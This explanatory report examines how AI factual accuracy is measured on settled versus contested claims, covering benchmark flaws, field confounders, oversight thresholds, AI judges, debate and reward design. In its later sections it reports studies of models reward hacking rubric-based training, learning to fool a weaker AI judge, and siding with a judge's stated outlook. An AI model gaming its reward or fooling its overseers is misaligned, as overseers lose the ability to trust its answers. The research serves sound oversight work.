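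The choice of source made a large difference, and combining sources did not always help. On a set of biomedical claims, Llama 3.3 70B gave the right verdict 43 per cent of the time with Wikipedia, 60 per cent with PubMed and 61 per cent with all three sources combined. On a set of political claims, all five models tested did 9 to 12 points worse with the combined sources than with Google alone.

Low confidence can mean just that a source doesn't cover the subject, as PubMed doesn't cover most politics. Some of the system's negations were also faulty. For the claim that 5 per cent of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight, it searched for evidence that 95 per cent is not. The two statements mean the same thing, so a document that supports the second doesn't contradict the first.

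Models may also weigh conflicting evidence badly. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) describes tests on artificial cases in which a text, a set of numbers and a forecast from an outside tool pointed to different conclusions. The models followed the most recent evidence more consistently than they followed information about which source was reliable. In a contested field, the latest study may be much weaker than the ones it contradicts.

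Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, gave eight models 3,602 questions, each with up to four abstracts. Reviewers had sorted the questions by whether the abstracts agreed, differed only because of study conditions such as the type of cell, really conflicted, or did not answer the question. The models tended to underestimate conflict, attributing 35 per cent of the real conflicts to study conditions and classing 30 per cent of the differences caused by study conditions as agreement.

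When the models had to answer the questions, however, they were often too cautious. For real conflicts, the benchmark required them to choose the better-supported conclusion and mention the opposing findings as limitations. Even when told to do this, the models matched the reviewers' conclusion only 4 to 34 per cent of the time. An automatic analysis attributed 69 per cent of the failures to answers that did not commit to a main conclusion.

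Some of those refusals may have been right. One question is whether ANP, a hormone from the heart, stimulates or inhibits renin, an enzyme from the kidneys. The rat studies found both effects, and the reference answer is inhibition. The reviewers kept only questions where they thought one side clearly had better evidence, but a handful of abstracts can't show whether physiologists consider the matter settled.

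### Taking one side and false balance

A model can mishandle conflicting sources by stating one side of an open question as settled, as when it writes that moderate drinking protects the heart. It can also make the opposite mistake, called false balance, by presenting a settled question as open, as when it writes that scientists disagree about whether smoking causes lung cancer.

The benchmarks reward different behaviour. An answer that only reports a conflict would do well on ConflictScore but fail Zhang and colleagues' questions about real conflicts. ConflictScore can also encourage false balance. Its test data pair a question about who wrote *Dreams From My Father* with some documents that correctly name Barack Obama and others altered to name Joe Biden. ConflictScore would flag the answer "Barack Obama" as conflicted, so an answer that presented the authorship as disputed could score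 better.

The first mistake also seems hard to prevent with instructions. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues gave three models 100 questions with conflicting sources, and about half of the claims in the answers were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Asking the models for more balanced answers changed that share by less than two percentage points. Some of the questions were matters of opinion, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, so not all of these claims were factual errors.

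A search can return documents on both sides of even a settled question, so the evaluator should find out what specialists think before deciding whether "experts disagree" is accurate or an error.

### Scoring content and strength separately

Because a single verdict mixes up false claims, overclaims and excessive caution, an evaluator should give two:

1. Before seeing any answers, have specialists record what the evidence supports, for whom, and how firmly. If specialists are divided, record that too.
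2. Split the answer into claims, but keep every hedge and limit attached to its claim.
3. Grade the content. Ignore how certain or sweeping the wording is, and mark the basic assertion as supported, contradicted or undecided. Treat a statement about what experts think as an assertion in its own right.
4. Unless the content is contradicted, grade the strength as too weak, right or too strong. A flat statement on an undecided question is too strong.
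5. Report the two sets of grades separately.

Suppose a model makes six claims about the drug from the start of this section.

| Claim | Evidence | Content | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| It prevents chest infections. | 30% of patients on the drug had one, against 50% on placebo | supported | too strong |
| In one trial, it reduced infections in adults who often had them. | the same trial | supported | right |
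| It may cause nausea in some patients. | 40% on the drug had nausea, against 10% on placebo | supported | too weak |
| It raises blood pressure. | blood pressure fell | contradicted | – |
| It works by calming the immune system. | specialists are evenly split between two explanations | undecided | too strong |
| Experts disagree about whether it is safe to take with alcohol. | 97% of specialists say it is unsafe | contradicted | – |

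Of the five claims that the evidence can settle, it supports three (60 per cent) and contradicts two. Of the four claims graded for strength, one is right, two are too strong and one is too weak. The contradicted claims are factual errors by the consensus standard, while the claims that are too strong are errors only by the confidence standard.

A strict true/false check would pass only the second and third claims, for a score of 33 per cent. A lenient check would also pass the first, and the fifth if it found a paper supporting that explanation, for a score of 67 per cent. The developer could not tell from either score that the model needs to correct two claims, tone down two others and be firmer about the nausea.

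## Comparing error rates between fields

The field where a model scores lowest may not be the one where it makes the most mistakes. In SciFactCheck, the automatic checks passed fewer claims in the social sciences and humanities than in the life sciences, as you would expect if contested fields produced more failures. But other researchers have found very high failure rates on questions that no expert disputes, and fields differ in several ways besides how contested they are.

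### High failure rates on undisputed questions

Experts don't argue about whether a paper exists. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten language models, without search tools, for references on about 25 topics in each of four fields, then looked for the papers in three scholarly databases. The share of citations without a confirmed match was 26.6 per cent in AI research, 39.4 per cent in biomedicine, 41.8 per cent in climate and environmental science, and 50.1 per cent in structural engineering.

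This order doesn't match how contested the fields are. Structural engineering had the worst citations, yet Lamers and colleagues found that papers in the physical sciences and engineering signalled disagreement less than half as often as biomedical papers.

The rates also overstate how many references the models made up. Naser scored each citation from 0 to 100 for its similarity to a real paper's title, authors and year, and counted anything below 80 as fabricated. Of the citations below 80, 58.3 per cent scored between 65 and 79. A model with web search checked 75 of these and found that 71 were real. With a cut-off of 65, the overall rate would fall from about 42 to 17 per cent. The rates for the four fields use the cut-off of 80, so the true gap between AI and structural engineering could be quite different.

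In real conversations, chatbot answers seem to be flagged for errors less often in contested fields than in settled ones, the reverse of what one might expect. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, studied 400 conversations that people had with chatbots in 2023, each with two questions and two answers. Annotators flagged errors in 31.4 per cent of the answers. The rate was 60 per cent for mathematics and number problems, and zero for the group labelled "Philosophy, Definitions & Legal Concepts".

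That zero is weak evidence. Software had sorted the conversations into 24 groups, so the average group had only about 17, and Ren and colleagues don't give the size of the philosophy group. If 16 per cent of all philosophy conversations contained an error, a sample of 17 would still have no errors about one time in 20. The label may also be misleading, because a language model chose it from a list of common words in the users' questions, which included "meaning", "life", "twins" and "sarcastic". Five other groups also had no errors, and judging by their labels, they contained mostly greetings, jokes, text corrections and tests of the chatbot.

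The high rate for mathematics is more believable, because the chatbots of 2023 were bad at arithmetic. But the rate also includes other kinds of failure. Across all topics, 94 of the 251 flagged answers either failed to address the question or contradicted themselves. Almost half of the conversations were with one small model, Vicuna-13B, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) found that failure rates varied even more between tasks. GPT-4's failure rate was 3 per cent for summaries of news articles, 13 per cent for biographies, and 86 per cent for yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The yes-or-no questions all have undisputed answers, so expert disagreement can't explain the 86 per cent.

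The design of the test explains some of the difference in error rates. Every number in the prime questions was prime, and the right answer to every senator and flight question was "no", so a model that always said "no" would have got all the prime questions wrong and all the others right. RedPajama 3B, a much weaker model than GPT-4, failed only 39 per cent of the time, so a habit of giving one answer may have mattered more than knowledge. Ravichander and colleagues also counted every statement in a summary separately but each yes-or-no question only once, so the 3 and 86 per cent are hard to compare.

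In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models about randomly selected US federal court cases. On questions with a recorded answer, the error rate ranged from 58 per cent for GPT-4 to 88 per cent for Llama 2. Most of these questions, such as which court decided a case or who wrote the majority opinion, have answers that lawyers don't dispute. For the question of whether a court had affirmed or reversed an earlier decision, Dahl and colleagues removed ambiguous outcomes, such as partial reversals. GPT-4's 58 per cent therefore reflects mistakes about basic facts of the cases rather than uncertainty in the law.

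### Disagreement between models

Some researchers measure how often models disagree with one another, which requires no answer key. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) presents a test of this kind by Lenz, which runs a fact-checking platform, and co-authors from Bocconi University and the American College of Sofia. Five models with web search, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judged 1,000 claims that users had submitted to the platform. Each model had to choose one of five verdicts from "true" to "false", give its reasoning in a few sentences and rate its confidence. The middle verdict, "mixed", was for claims with both accurate and inaccurate elements. The scale had no verdict for claims on which experts disagree or evidence is missing.

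All five models gave a usable verdict on 997 claims, and at least one differed from the others on 63 per cent of them. The last column of the table shows how often the two most different verdicts on a claim were at least two steps apart, such as "true" and "mixed".

| Field | Claims | Any disagreement | Two or more steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 181 | 75% | 30% |
| Politics | 173 | 66% | 25% |
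| Technology | 58 | 66% | 19% |
| Law | 62 | 65% | 29% |
| Finance | 53 | 62% | 26% |
| Science | 156 | 61% | 22% |
| General | 150 | 59% | 24% |
| History | 164 | 54% | 13% |

The difference between health and history is too large to be chance, but most of the other fields are too close to rank. The low figure for history is surprising if disagreement between models reflects disagreement between experts, because Lamers and colleagues found more signs of dispute in the social sciences and humanities than in biomedicine. The figure may be low because users mostly asked about names and dates.

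If exactly one verdict is right for each claim, the disagreement between models means that at least 1,130 of the 4,985 verdicts, or 23 per cent, are wrong. But many claims could reasonably get either of two neighbouring verdicts, and on 40 per cent of the claims the models differed by only one step. The models could also all be wrong when they agree. Without an answer key, nobody can tell whether the models made more mistakes about health than about history.

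Many of the claims that divided the models most don't divide experts. The models gave verdicts from "true" to "false" on whether a lossless copy of an obscure album exists, and on whether slavery is illegal in every country. They were just as divided on a health claim about the price of "a recommended initial course of 6–10 sessions" at clinics in Auckland, which doesn't name the treatment. Missing evidence and vague wording are more likely explanations for these disagreements than scientific controversy. Lenz also has a commercial reason to show that people shouldn't rely on a single chatbot, though it has published the claims and verdicts for others to check.

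### Other differences between fields

Fields differ in ways other than contestedness, and some of these differences, called confounders, also affect the failure rate. Someone comparing fields can mistake their effects for the effect of contestedness. At least five confounders are likely to matter here.

Models tend to know more about topics that appear often in their training text. Naser attributes the citation results to this, noting that AI researchers publish much of their work free online, while structural engineers mostly publish in subscription journals. This is an inference, since the study did not measure what the models were trained on, but other comparisons support it. Requests for recent papers failed more often than requests for classic ones (74.1 against 55.0 per cent), and this was true of all ten models. Both rates are above the overall 42 per cent, presumably because the overall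 figure includes prompts in which models chose papers from a list. Linardon and colleagues, whom Naser cites, found that GPT-4o made up 28 to 29 per cent of its references on less familiar mental disorders but 6 per cent on major depression. In law, Dahl and colleagues found fewer errors about better-known cases and more prominent courts.

Models sometimes get a fact wrong even when their training data covers it. Ravichander and colleagues looked into wrong answers about where US senators had studied and found that the correct information was often in a public dataset of web text, which they used as a stand-in for the models' training data.

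Error rates also depend on what evidence the model and the checker can access. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested commercial legal research tools that look up documents before answering. The tools made a false statement, or wrongly said that a source supported them, in 17 to 33 per cent of their answers. GPT-4 did worse on the same questions. Because the questions were the same, contestedness can't explain the difference, which probably came from the documents. Magesh and colleagues also point out that legal questions often have no single clear answer, and that sometimes no set of documents settles them. Contestedness can therefore cause failures indirectly, by leaving a model with no definite answer to find.

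The databases used to check citations can also cover some fields better than others. Semantic Scholar, one of the databases in the citation audit, is particularly strong in computer science and biomedicine. A real paper on bridge design may have been less likely to be found than a real paper on language models, which would make the error rate for structural engineering look higher than it is.

Fields also differ in how specific their claims are. "Triphosgene boils at a high temperature" is almost impossible to mark wrong, but a question in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factual tests from Google, accepts only a boiling point between 203 and 206 °C. If a model gives exact figures in chemistry and general descriptions in philosophy, it will probably fail more often in chemistry. A model could also do badly in a field just because users ask it harder questions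 there. Dahl and colleagues found that errors increased as their questions moved from a legal case's basic details to its content and its relationship to other cases.

The share of statements that can be checked also affects the error rate. Suppose a model makes 100 statements about ethics, 40 of them checkable, and four of those 40 are wrong. Its error rate is 4 per cent of all statements or 10 per cent of the checkable ones. If a checker marks the other 60 as unsupported, the failure rate is 64 per cent. Unanswered questions cause a similar problem. Two of the legal research tools, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, each gave false information on about 17 per cent of questions. But Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer, or gave no proper support, more than 60 per cent of the time. If we count only complete answers, about 21 per cent were false for Lexis+ AI and at least 42 per cent for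 Ask Practical Law AI.

The choice of questions can hide differences between fields or create them. For one of the tests on the FACTS leaderboard, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues kept only questions that five other models had all got wrong. They treated answers on disputed topics as inaccurate, and either corrected the questions or threw them out. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate questions each in chemistry and history, and the five models all fail on 50 chemistry questions and 400 history questions. A new model that correctly answered half of the questions that were kept would score 50 per cent in both fields. If it also correctly answered every question that the filter removed, its accuracy on the full sets would be 97.5 per cent in chemistry and 80 per cent in history.

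*AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models correct a false statement in a user's question about health, finance or law, using different sources for each field. The health questions came from a fact-checking dataset, from which the researchers kept only claims that the evidence supported, dropping those with too little evidence to decide. The basic finance questions came from facts that GPT-5 had generated, and the advanced ones from textbooks. The law questions came from accepted answers on a legal discussion website. If a model does better in health than in law, this could be because the uncertain health claims had been removed.

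### An audit of two fields

An evaluator can learn much more from a comparison by finding out why each claim failed. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims in each of two invented fields, A and B (not the ones used earlier to explain the error floor). In field A, 100 claims fail an ordinary check, and in field B, 250 do. A panel of specialists then decides the main cause of each failure.

| Cause of failure | Field A | Field B | Contribution to the gap |
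|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is wrong | 70 | 75 | 0.5 points |
| The answer key is wrong | 10 | 25 | 1.5 points |
| Experts are split | 10 | 90 | 8 points |
| There is no usable evidence | 10 | 60 | 5 points |
| All failures | 100 | 250 | 15 points |

The recorded failure rate is 10 per cent in field A and 25 per cent in field B, but the rate of known factual errors is 7 per cent in A and 7.5 per cent in B. With 1,000 claims per field, a difference of half a point could easily be due to chance. Someone who treated every failure as an error would think the model was two and a half times as error-prone in field B. More than half of the 15-point gap in failure rates comes from disagreement between experts, and another third comes from missing evidence.

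The model may still be less reliable in field B than these error rates suggest, because some of the claims without evidence could be false. If all of them were false, the error rate would be 8 per cent in field A and 13.5 per cent in field B. The panel should search harder for evidence on a sample of these claims and report a range for the rest. It should also check a sample of the claims that passed, because a bad answer key can accept false claims as well as reject true ones.

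The standard of error matters even more. The 7 and 7.5 per cent figures don't count any claim on which experts are split, but by the confidence standard, stating either side flatly is an error. Suppose every split is 60/40, the model always takes the majority side, and one randomly chosen expert checked each claim. On average, 40 per cent of the model's claims on divided questions would fail, so the 90 failures in field B would imply about 225 such claims, of which 135 passed.

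If the model flatly stated all 225 claims on divided questions in field B, its error rate there would be 300 out of 1,000, or 30 per cent. In field A, with only 25 such claims, the same calculation gives 9.5 per cent. Field B therefore gives a model many more opportunities to overclaim, but a model that accurately described the disagreement would add no errors in either field.

### A study that would isolate contestedness

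To find out whether contestedness itself causes errors, researchers would need to compare settled and contested claims that are otherwise alike. The simplest way is to stay within one field. "Smoking raises the risk of heart disease" and "moderate drinking lowers the risk of heart disease" are both well-known claims about the effect of a habit on the same illness, but experts agree only about smoking. A study could match many such pairs:

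1. Collect candidate claims from one field and ask at least 20 specialists to judge each. Call a claim settled if at least 95 per cent agree, and contested if no view has more than 65 per cent support. Leave out the claims in between.
2. Match each contested claim with a settled one that is about equally specific and appears about equally often in a public collection of training text. The two should also have similar amounts of accessible evidence.
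3. Ask the models about both claims in the same way and with the same search tools. Don't remove questions because models find them easy or hard.
4. Run an ordinary check on the answers, using the same kinds of sources for both groups. Then have specialists who haven't seen the results decide why each failed claim failed.
5. Ask the models what share of specialists accept each claim, and compare their answers with the survey. This applies one standard to both groups.
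6. Ask about undisputed facts on the same topics, such as how many people took part in an important trial.

The last two steps help separate the possible explanations. If contested claims fail ordinary checks more often, but the models describe expert opinion equally well for contested and uncontested claims, the check is probably causing the extra failures. If the models describe expert opinion less accurately for contested claims, they are making real mistakes about the state of the field. If they also get more undisputed facts wrong on contested topics, conflicting material in their training text may be making them less accurate in general.

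Matching also simplifies the analysis, because researchers can ignore the pairs in which both claims pass or both fail. Suppose there are 400 pairs. In 60 of them only the contested claim leads to an error, and in 30 only the settled one does. The difference is (60 − 30)/400, or 7.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 12 points. With 100 pairs and the same proportions, the interval would be about −2 to 17 points, so researchers couldn't rule out that contestedness makes no difference.

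Matching settled and contested claims by coverage and evidence could be difficult. Famous disputes attract a lot of writing, so researchers might struggle to find equally well-covered settled claims that aren't trivial. If experts disagree about a question because good evidence is scarce, matching on evidence also removes part of what makes the question contested. Researchers should report the difference in error rates both before and after matching. A gap that disappears after matching would suggest that models make more errors on contested claims because evidence is scarce, not because experts disagree.

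None of the studies compared above used this design. Dahl and colleagues came closest by comparing cases within one field, but they varied how prominent the cases were, not how much lawyers disagreed about them. A follow-up study could fairly easily compare unanimous Supreme Court decisions with five-to-four decisions, matched on age and prominence. Questions about courts, authors and outcomes would have undisputed answers in both groups, so a higher error rate for the divided decisions would be evidence that models are less accurate about contested subjects even when the facts asked about are undisputed.

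## Setting oversight field by field

The supervisor of an AI system has to decide which of its claims to check, who should check them and how many failures to accept. Domain-aware oversight uses different rules for different fields or kinds of claim. The rules should depend first on the kind of claim, because a single answer about nutrition can include both a settled claim, such as the vitamin C content of an orange, and a contested one, such as that red wine is good for the heart. The field matters later, when the supervisor decides who is qualified to judge, how soon an entry in the answer key goes out of date and how much harm an error could do.

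### Routing each claim

| Kind of claim | Check | Error | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | Automatic check against a key, with people rechecking a sample | Contradicts the consensus | Answer plainly |
| Moving | Automatic check against dated sources | Presents an old view as current | Give the latest view and say what changed |
| Split | Panel of specialists that reports its split | States one side as settled, or misreports the split | Present the main positions |
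| Without usable evidence | Specialist search | Asserts the claim anyway | Say that it doesn't know |

When specialists sort a sample of the claims and a language model sorts the rest, the wording of the request matters. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) had models predict how people would divide when labelling hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. On the most divided items, asking for the percentage directly beat asking for a label ten times and counting the results in 98 per cent of matched comparisons. A supervisor should therefore ask the model "What share of specialists would accept this claim?" The supervisor should also compare the replies with the specialists' sample, because predicting opinions about hate speech is a different task from predicting opinions about superconductors.

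Disagreement between sources is another clue. The confidence scores that Biswas and Uzuner recorded for each source can differ even when all the sources lead to the same verdict. A wide spread is a good reason for a person to look at the claim, but it isn't enough to call the claim contested.

A claim should go to the panel when it is unclear whether experts agree on it. Sending a settled claim there wastes some expert time, but a disputed claim sent to the automatic check gets a firm verdict, and probably nobody will look at it again.

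### Failure thresholds

A single limit on failures can't suit every field. A limit of 5 per cent may be reasonable for claims on which specialists split 98/2, but if they split 60/40, every system that has to take a side would exceed it.

A supervisor who needs one limit per field can add a margin to the field's error floor. With a margin of three percentage points, floors of 5.8 and 21 per cent would give limits of 8.8 and 24 per cent. Many real mistakes could go unnoticed under a limit of 24 per cent, so failures on settled claims still need their own limit.

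For split claims, it's better to compare the model's account of expert opinion with the panel's. The tolerance for differences between them has to allow for panel size. If 60 per cent of a field accepts a claim, a panel of 20 could easily report from 40 to 80 per cent, so a tolerance much below 20 points would fail accurate models.

Human performance can also set the limit, though the comparison is easy to get wrong. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined AI judges of code summaries, code readability and the messages programmers write to explain code changes. It compared each judge with a human rater held out of the panel. The best judges from the original studies did worse than the held-out humans overall, and three newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, brought no consistent improvement.

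On the most disputed items, however, the AI judges sometimes seemed to beat people. Much of this apparent advantage came from how the researchers selected the items. If you pick items because certain raters disagreed about them, those raters will look unreliable on those items, while a judge whose ratings weren't used to pick them won't. When He and colleagues put a human in the AI's place on the disputed code summaries, the human showed a similar advantage. A supervisor should therefore use one group of specialists to sort the claims and another to score them.

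### Answering, presenting positions or abstaining

On a settled question, whether the AI should answer depends on its confidence and on the cost of being wrong. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and abstaining scores zero. Answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above

c/(1 + c)

If a wrong answer about a drug dose does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the AI should answer only when it is more than 80 per cent confident. For the date of a battle, the harm and the good might be equal, in which case the AI should answer whenever it is more than 50 per cent confident.

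If applied mechanically, this rule would stop the AI from commenting on most split claims. A model that is 60 per cent confident in one explanation of electron pairing may still be 95 per cent confident that physicists disagree about it, and it can safely tell the user about the disagreement. It should also say roughly how much support each position has, or a view held by 3 per cent of specialists will look equal to one held by the other 97 per cent.

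People who have to act need more than a list of positions. If a patient is choosing between surgery and medication, the AI can say which option the current guideline recommends, why some doctors prefer the other, and which facts about the patient would change the recommendation. It should abstain when it lacks those facts or usable evidence, and say which is missing.

### Dividing a fixed budget of expert hours

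The audit in the previous section covered two fields. In field A, which is mostly settled, 100 of 1,000 claims failed the check, and 70 of those were errors. In field B, which is more contested, 250 failed, and 75 of those were errors. Suppose the supervisor has 28 expert hours for a new batch with the same pattern, and an expert can review five failed claims an hour.

Dividing the hours in proportion to recorded failures gives field B two and a half times as many as field A, while using likely errors instead gives the two fields almost equal shares.

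| Basis for the division | Hours, A and B | Failures reviewed, A and B | Errors found, A and B | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded failures | 8 and 20 | 40 and 100 | 28 and 30 | 87 |
| Likely errors | 14 and 14 | 70 and 70 | 49 and 21 | 75 |

Under the first division, the experts miss 42 of the 70 errors in the settled field A, because they spend more than a third of their time in the contested field B on claims their colleagues disagree about. Under the second, they find 12 more errors overall but miss 54 of the 75 in field B. Which division is better depends on how harmful the errors in each field are. The experts find 3.5 errors an hour in field A and only 1.5 in field B, so an hour is better spent in field B only if an error there is more than 2.3 times as harmful as one in field A.

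Sorting the claims first helps more than moving hours between fields. If earlier surveys have identified the split claims, the supervisor can take them out of the queue, leaving 90 failures in field A and 160 in field B. Dividing the hours evenly, as before, would then find about 87 errors instead of 70. The split claims still need a panel, but a single expert couldn't have resolved them anyway.

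Neither division covers claims that passed, which in field B could include about 135 split claims stated as settled. Checking 25 randomly chosen claims that passed would take five hours, less than a fifth of the budget, and would probably turn up four or five such split claims.

### AI judges in place of a panel

Expert hours are expensive, so supervisors will want to use AI judges. The available evidence supports this much better for settled claims than for contested ones. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports a test in which five models and three people rated the same items. When they rated the quality of the work, agreement between models and people was 88 per cent as high as agreement among people. On two more subjective scales, it was 58 and 66 per cent as high.

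In a Thai experiment, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three bar examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 essay answers. The marking rules determined the grade for ten of them, and everyone gave those similar marks. The other five answered a question for which the rules don't say how to mark a correct conclusion that leaves out the decisive section of the legal code. When an answer did this, two examiners gave it 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave it 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 marked in or near the range of the first two examiners, and none reproduced the third examiner's marks.

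The minority here was one examiner, who may simply be harsh. But a supervisor who replaced the examiners with the models would have seen near-agreement where qualified people split two to one. Adding more models to the panel doesn't fix this if they all lean the same way. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that developers usually choose an AI judge for its agreement with a human panel, which favours judges that follow the majority.

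### Debate and critique

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge, human or AI, picks one. Researchers hope each debater will expose flaws in the other's argument that the judge couldn't find alone. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate and consultancy on claims about Covid-19. Half of the human judges held mainstream views of the pandemic and half were sceptics. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Consultancy, which uses a single adviser, lowered it slightly overall, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. The risk was greatest when the adviser argued against a judge who was already right. Only 40 per cent of mainstream judges in that position kept the correct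 answer.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of their human judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

| Study | Judges | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | people | 63% | 70% |
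| Carro and colleagues | people | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Human accuracy did improve, but was still not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues raised groups' accuracy from 46 to 65 per cent by weighting each member's vote in proportion to their confidence. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, and forcing AI judges to agree lowered theirs from 49 to 44 per cent. Panel members should therefore vote separately, and the panel should report their votes.

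Critique takes less computation than a full debate and may work as well. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a critic agree or disagree with another model's solution to a programming or logic problem. In three of five model pairings, this improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two it made no difference. Critique helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, so the supervisor can skip the rebuttals.

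All of these claims and problems had known answers. Even the Covid-19 claims were controversial only among the public, not among the experts who had verified them. There is much less evidence on questions without an agreed answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) describes debates on subjective questions, in which models tended to choose the side that suited the judge's stated outlook, and judges favoured whoever spoke second. Nobody could calculate accuracy, because the questions had no right answer.

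Some methods could hide a real dispute. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the two advisers work through their differences step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judges by 6.3 per cent on average and made stronger ones slightly worse. But if specialists are split, two advisers who reach agreement will make the question look more settled to the judge than it is in the field.

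Researchers could still test debate on contested claims by asking judges, before and after a debate, what share of specialists accept the claim, and comparing the answers with a survey of specialists. A debate that moved judges from "it's settled" towards the true split would have helped, whichever side won.

### What a reward teaches about contested claims

Developers also use checks as rewards during training, so a bad rule for contested claims can affect a model long before a supervisor sees it. Under the simplest reward, an answer scores 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. Suppose specialists split 60/40 on many claims, and the key records the verdict of one randomly chosen specialist for each. Stating the majority view then scores 0.6 on average, and stating the minority view scores 0.4. Answering "Specialists disagree" always scores 0 because it never matches the key, so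 the model learns to state the majority view without qualification.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state their confidence as well, and used the reward

a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. They proved that a model maximises this reward by choosing the answer most likely to match and stating its true chance of matching. On the 60/40 claims, the majority view earns an average of 0.20 with a confidence of 100 per cent and 0.36 with a confidence of 60 per cent.

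This works only if the answer key preserves the split among specialists. If the developer replaces their verdicts with a majority vote, the majority view always matches the key, and the reward is highest when the model states that view with 100 per cent confidence. This trains the model to overclaim, even with a reward designed to prevent it.

In experiments on questions with known answers, the extra term cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03, with almost no loss of accuracy. Some evidence also suggests that single-answer rewards make a model worse at predicting disagreement. Ni and colleagues compared reasoning models trained with such rewards to related models trained on human feedback. On the items with the most disagreement, the reasoning models predicted the split better in only 18 per cent of comparisons.

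Reward models, which score answers in place of people, can have the same fault. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that standard reward models gave decisive scores even where human annotators disagreed. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes one that predicts a distribution of scores, which more often has several peaks when people disagree. The method in *Judging the Judges* (2026) neutralises the reward when two AI judges strongly disagree, so the answer has no effect on training. This avoids teaching the model a doubtful verdict, but the model also learns nothing from many of the cases where it most needs to learn how to describe a dispute.

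### What rubrics change

A rubric can reward the description directly. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, score an answer by the weighted share of criteria that it meets, so a single answer key is just a rubric with one criterion. One version of their method gives essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A rubric for the question of what pairs electrons in copper-based superconductors might be:

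- says that physicists have not settled the question (1)
- names at least two proposed mechanisms (0.7)
- mentions magnetic fluctuations (0.3)

An answer that credits magnetic fluctuations without qualification would score 0.3/2, or 0.15, whereas it would have scored 1 against a key that listed magnetic fluctuations as the answer.

Gunjal and colleagues' best version of rubric-based training scored up to 31 per cent higher on HealthBench than training based on a judge's overall rating. But a language model wrote most of the rubrics from reference answers, and the results were worse when it wrote them without those answers. If a reference answer favours one side of a dispute, the rubric probably will too.

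Models also learn to exploit rubrics. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger judges recheck the credit the models earned. With a weak checker, the share of newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With a stronger checker, the share stayed below 30 per cent in both fields.

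For about a sixth of the wrongly credited criteria, the answer lacked a required reason, contrast or qualifier. In a contested claim, the qualifier may be the most important part. Even with the strong checker, training made answers more complete but less accurate, and judges without the rubric preferred the original model. Rubrics for contested claims should therefore deduct points for unsupported statements as well as reward the required ones.

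Matching the method to the type of problem can help in training as well as in supervision, so developers can use more than one kind of reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining exact checks for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) added a critic during training on mathematics. Without one, the model learned to fool its weaker AI judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent before falling. With a critic, it reached 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level, while training on the true answers gave 77.3 per cent. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words because in early runs it won by writing at length. They could detect this because they had the true answers, but a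 developer working with a contested claim might not notice that the longer argument was winning.

### "It's contested" as an excuse

Labelling claims as contested before anyone sees the answers stops developers from calling their model's mistakes contested afterwards, but they can still use the label too freely. The supervisor should also require evidence for each "contested" label, such as a survey or named specialists on both sides, and publish the share of claims with that label. If the share rises from 10 to 30 per cent between two versions of a test, readers can ask why.

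The "contested" label shouldn't excuse every error in a claim, either. A model that names the wrong rival theory, invents a trial or says that experts are evenly split when 90 per cent agree has made an ordinary factual error, even though the underlying question is open.

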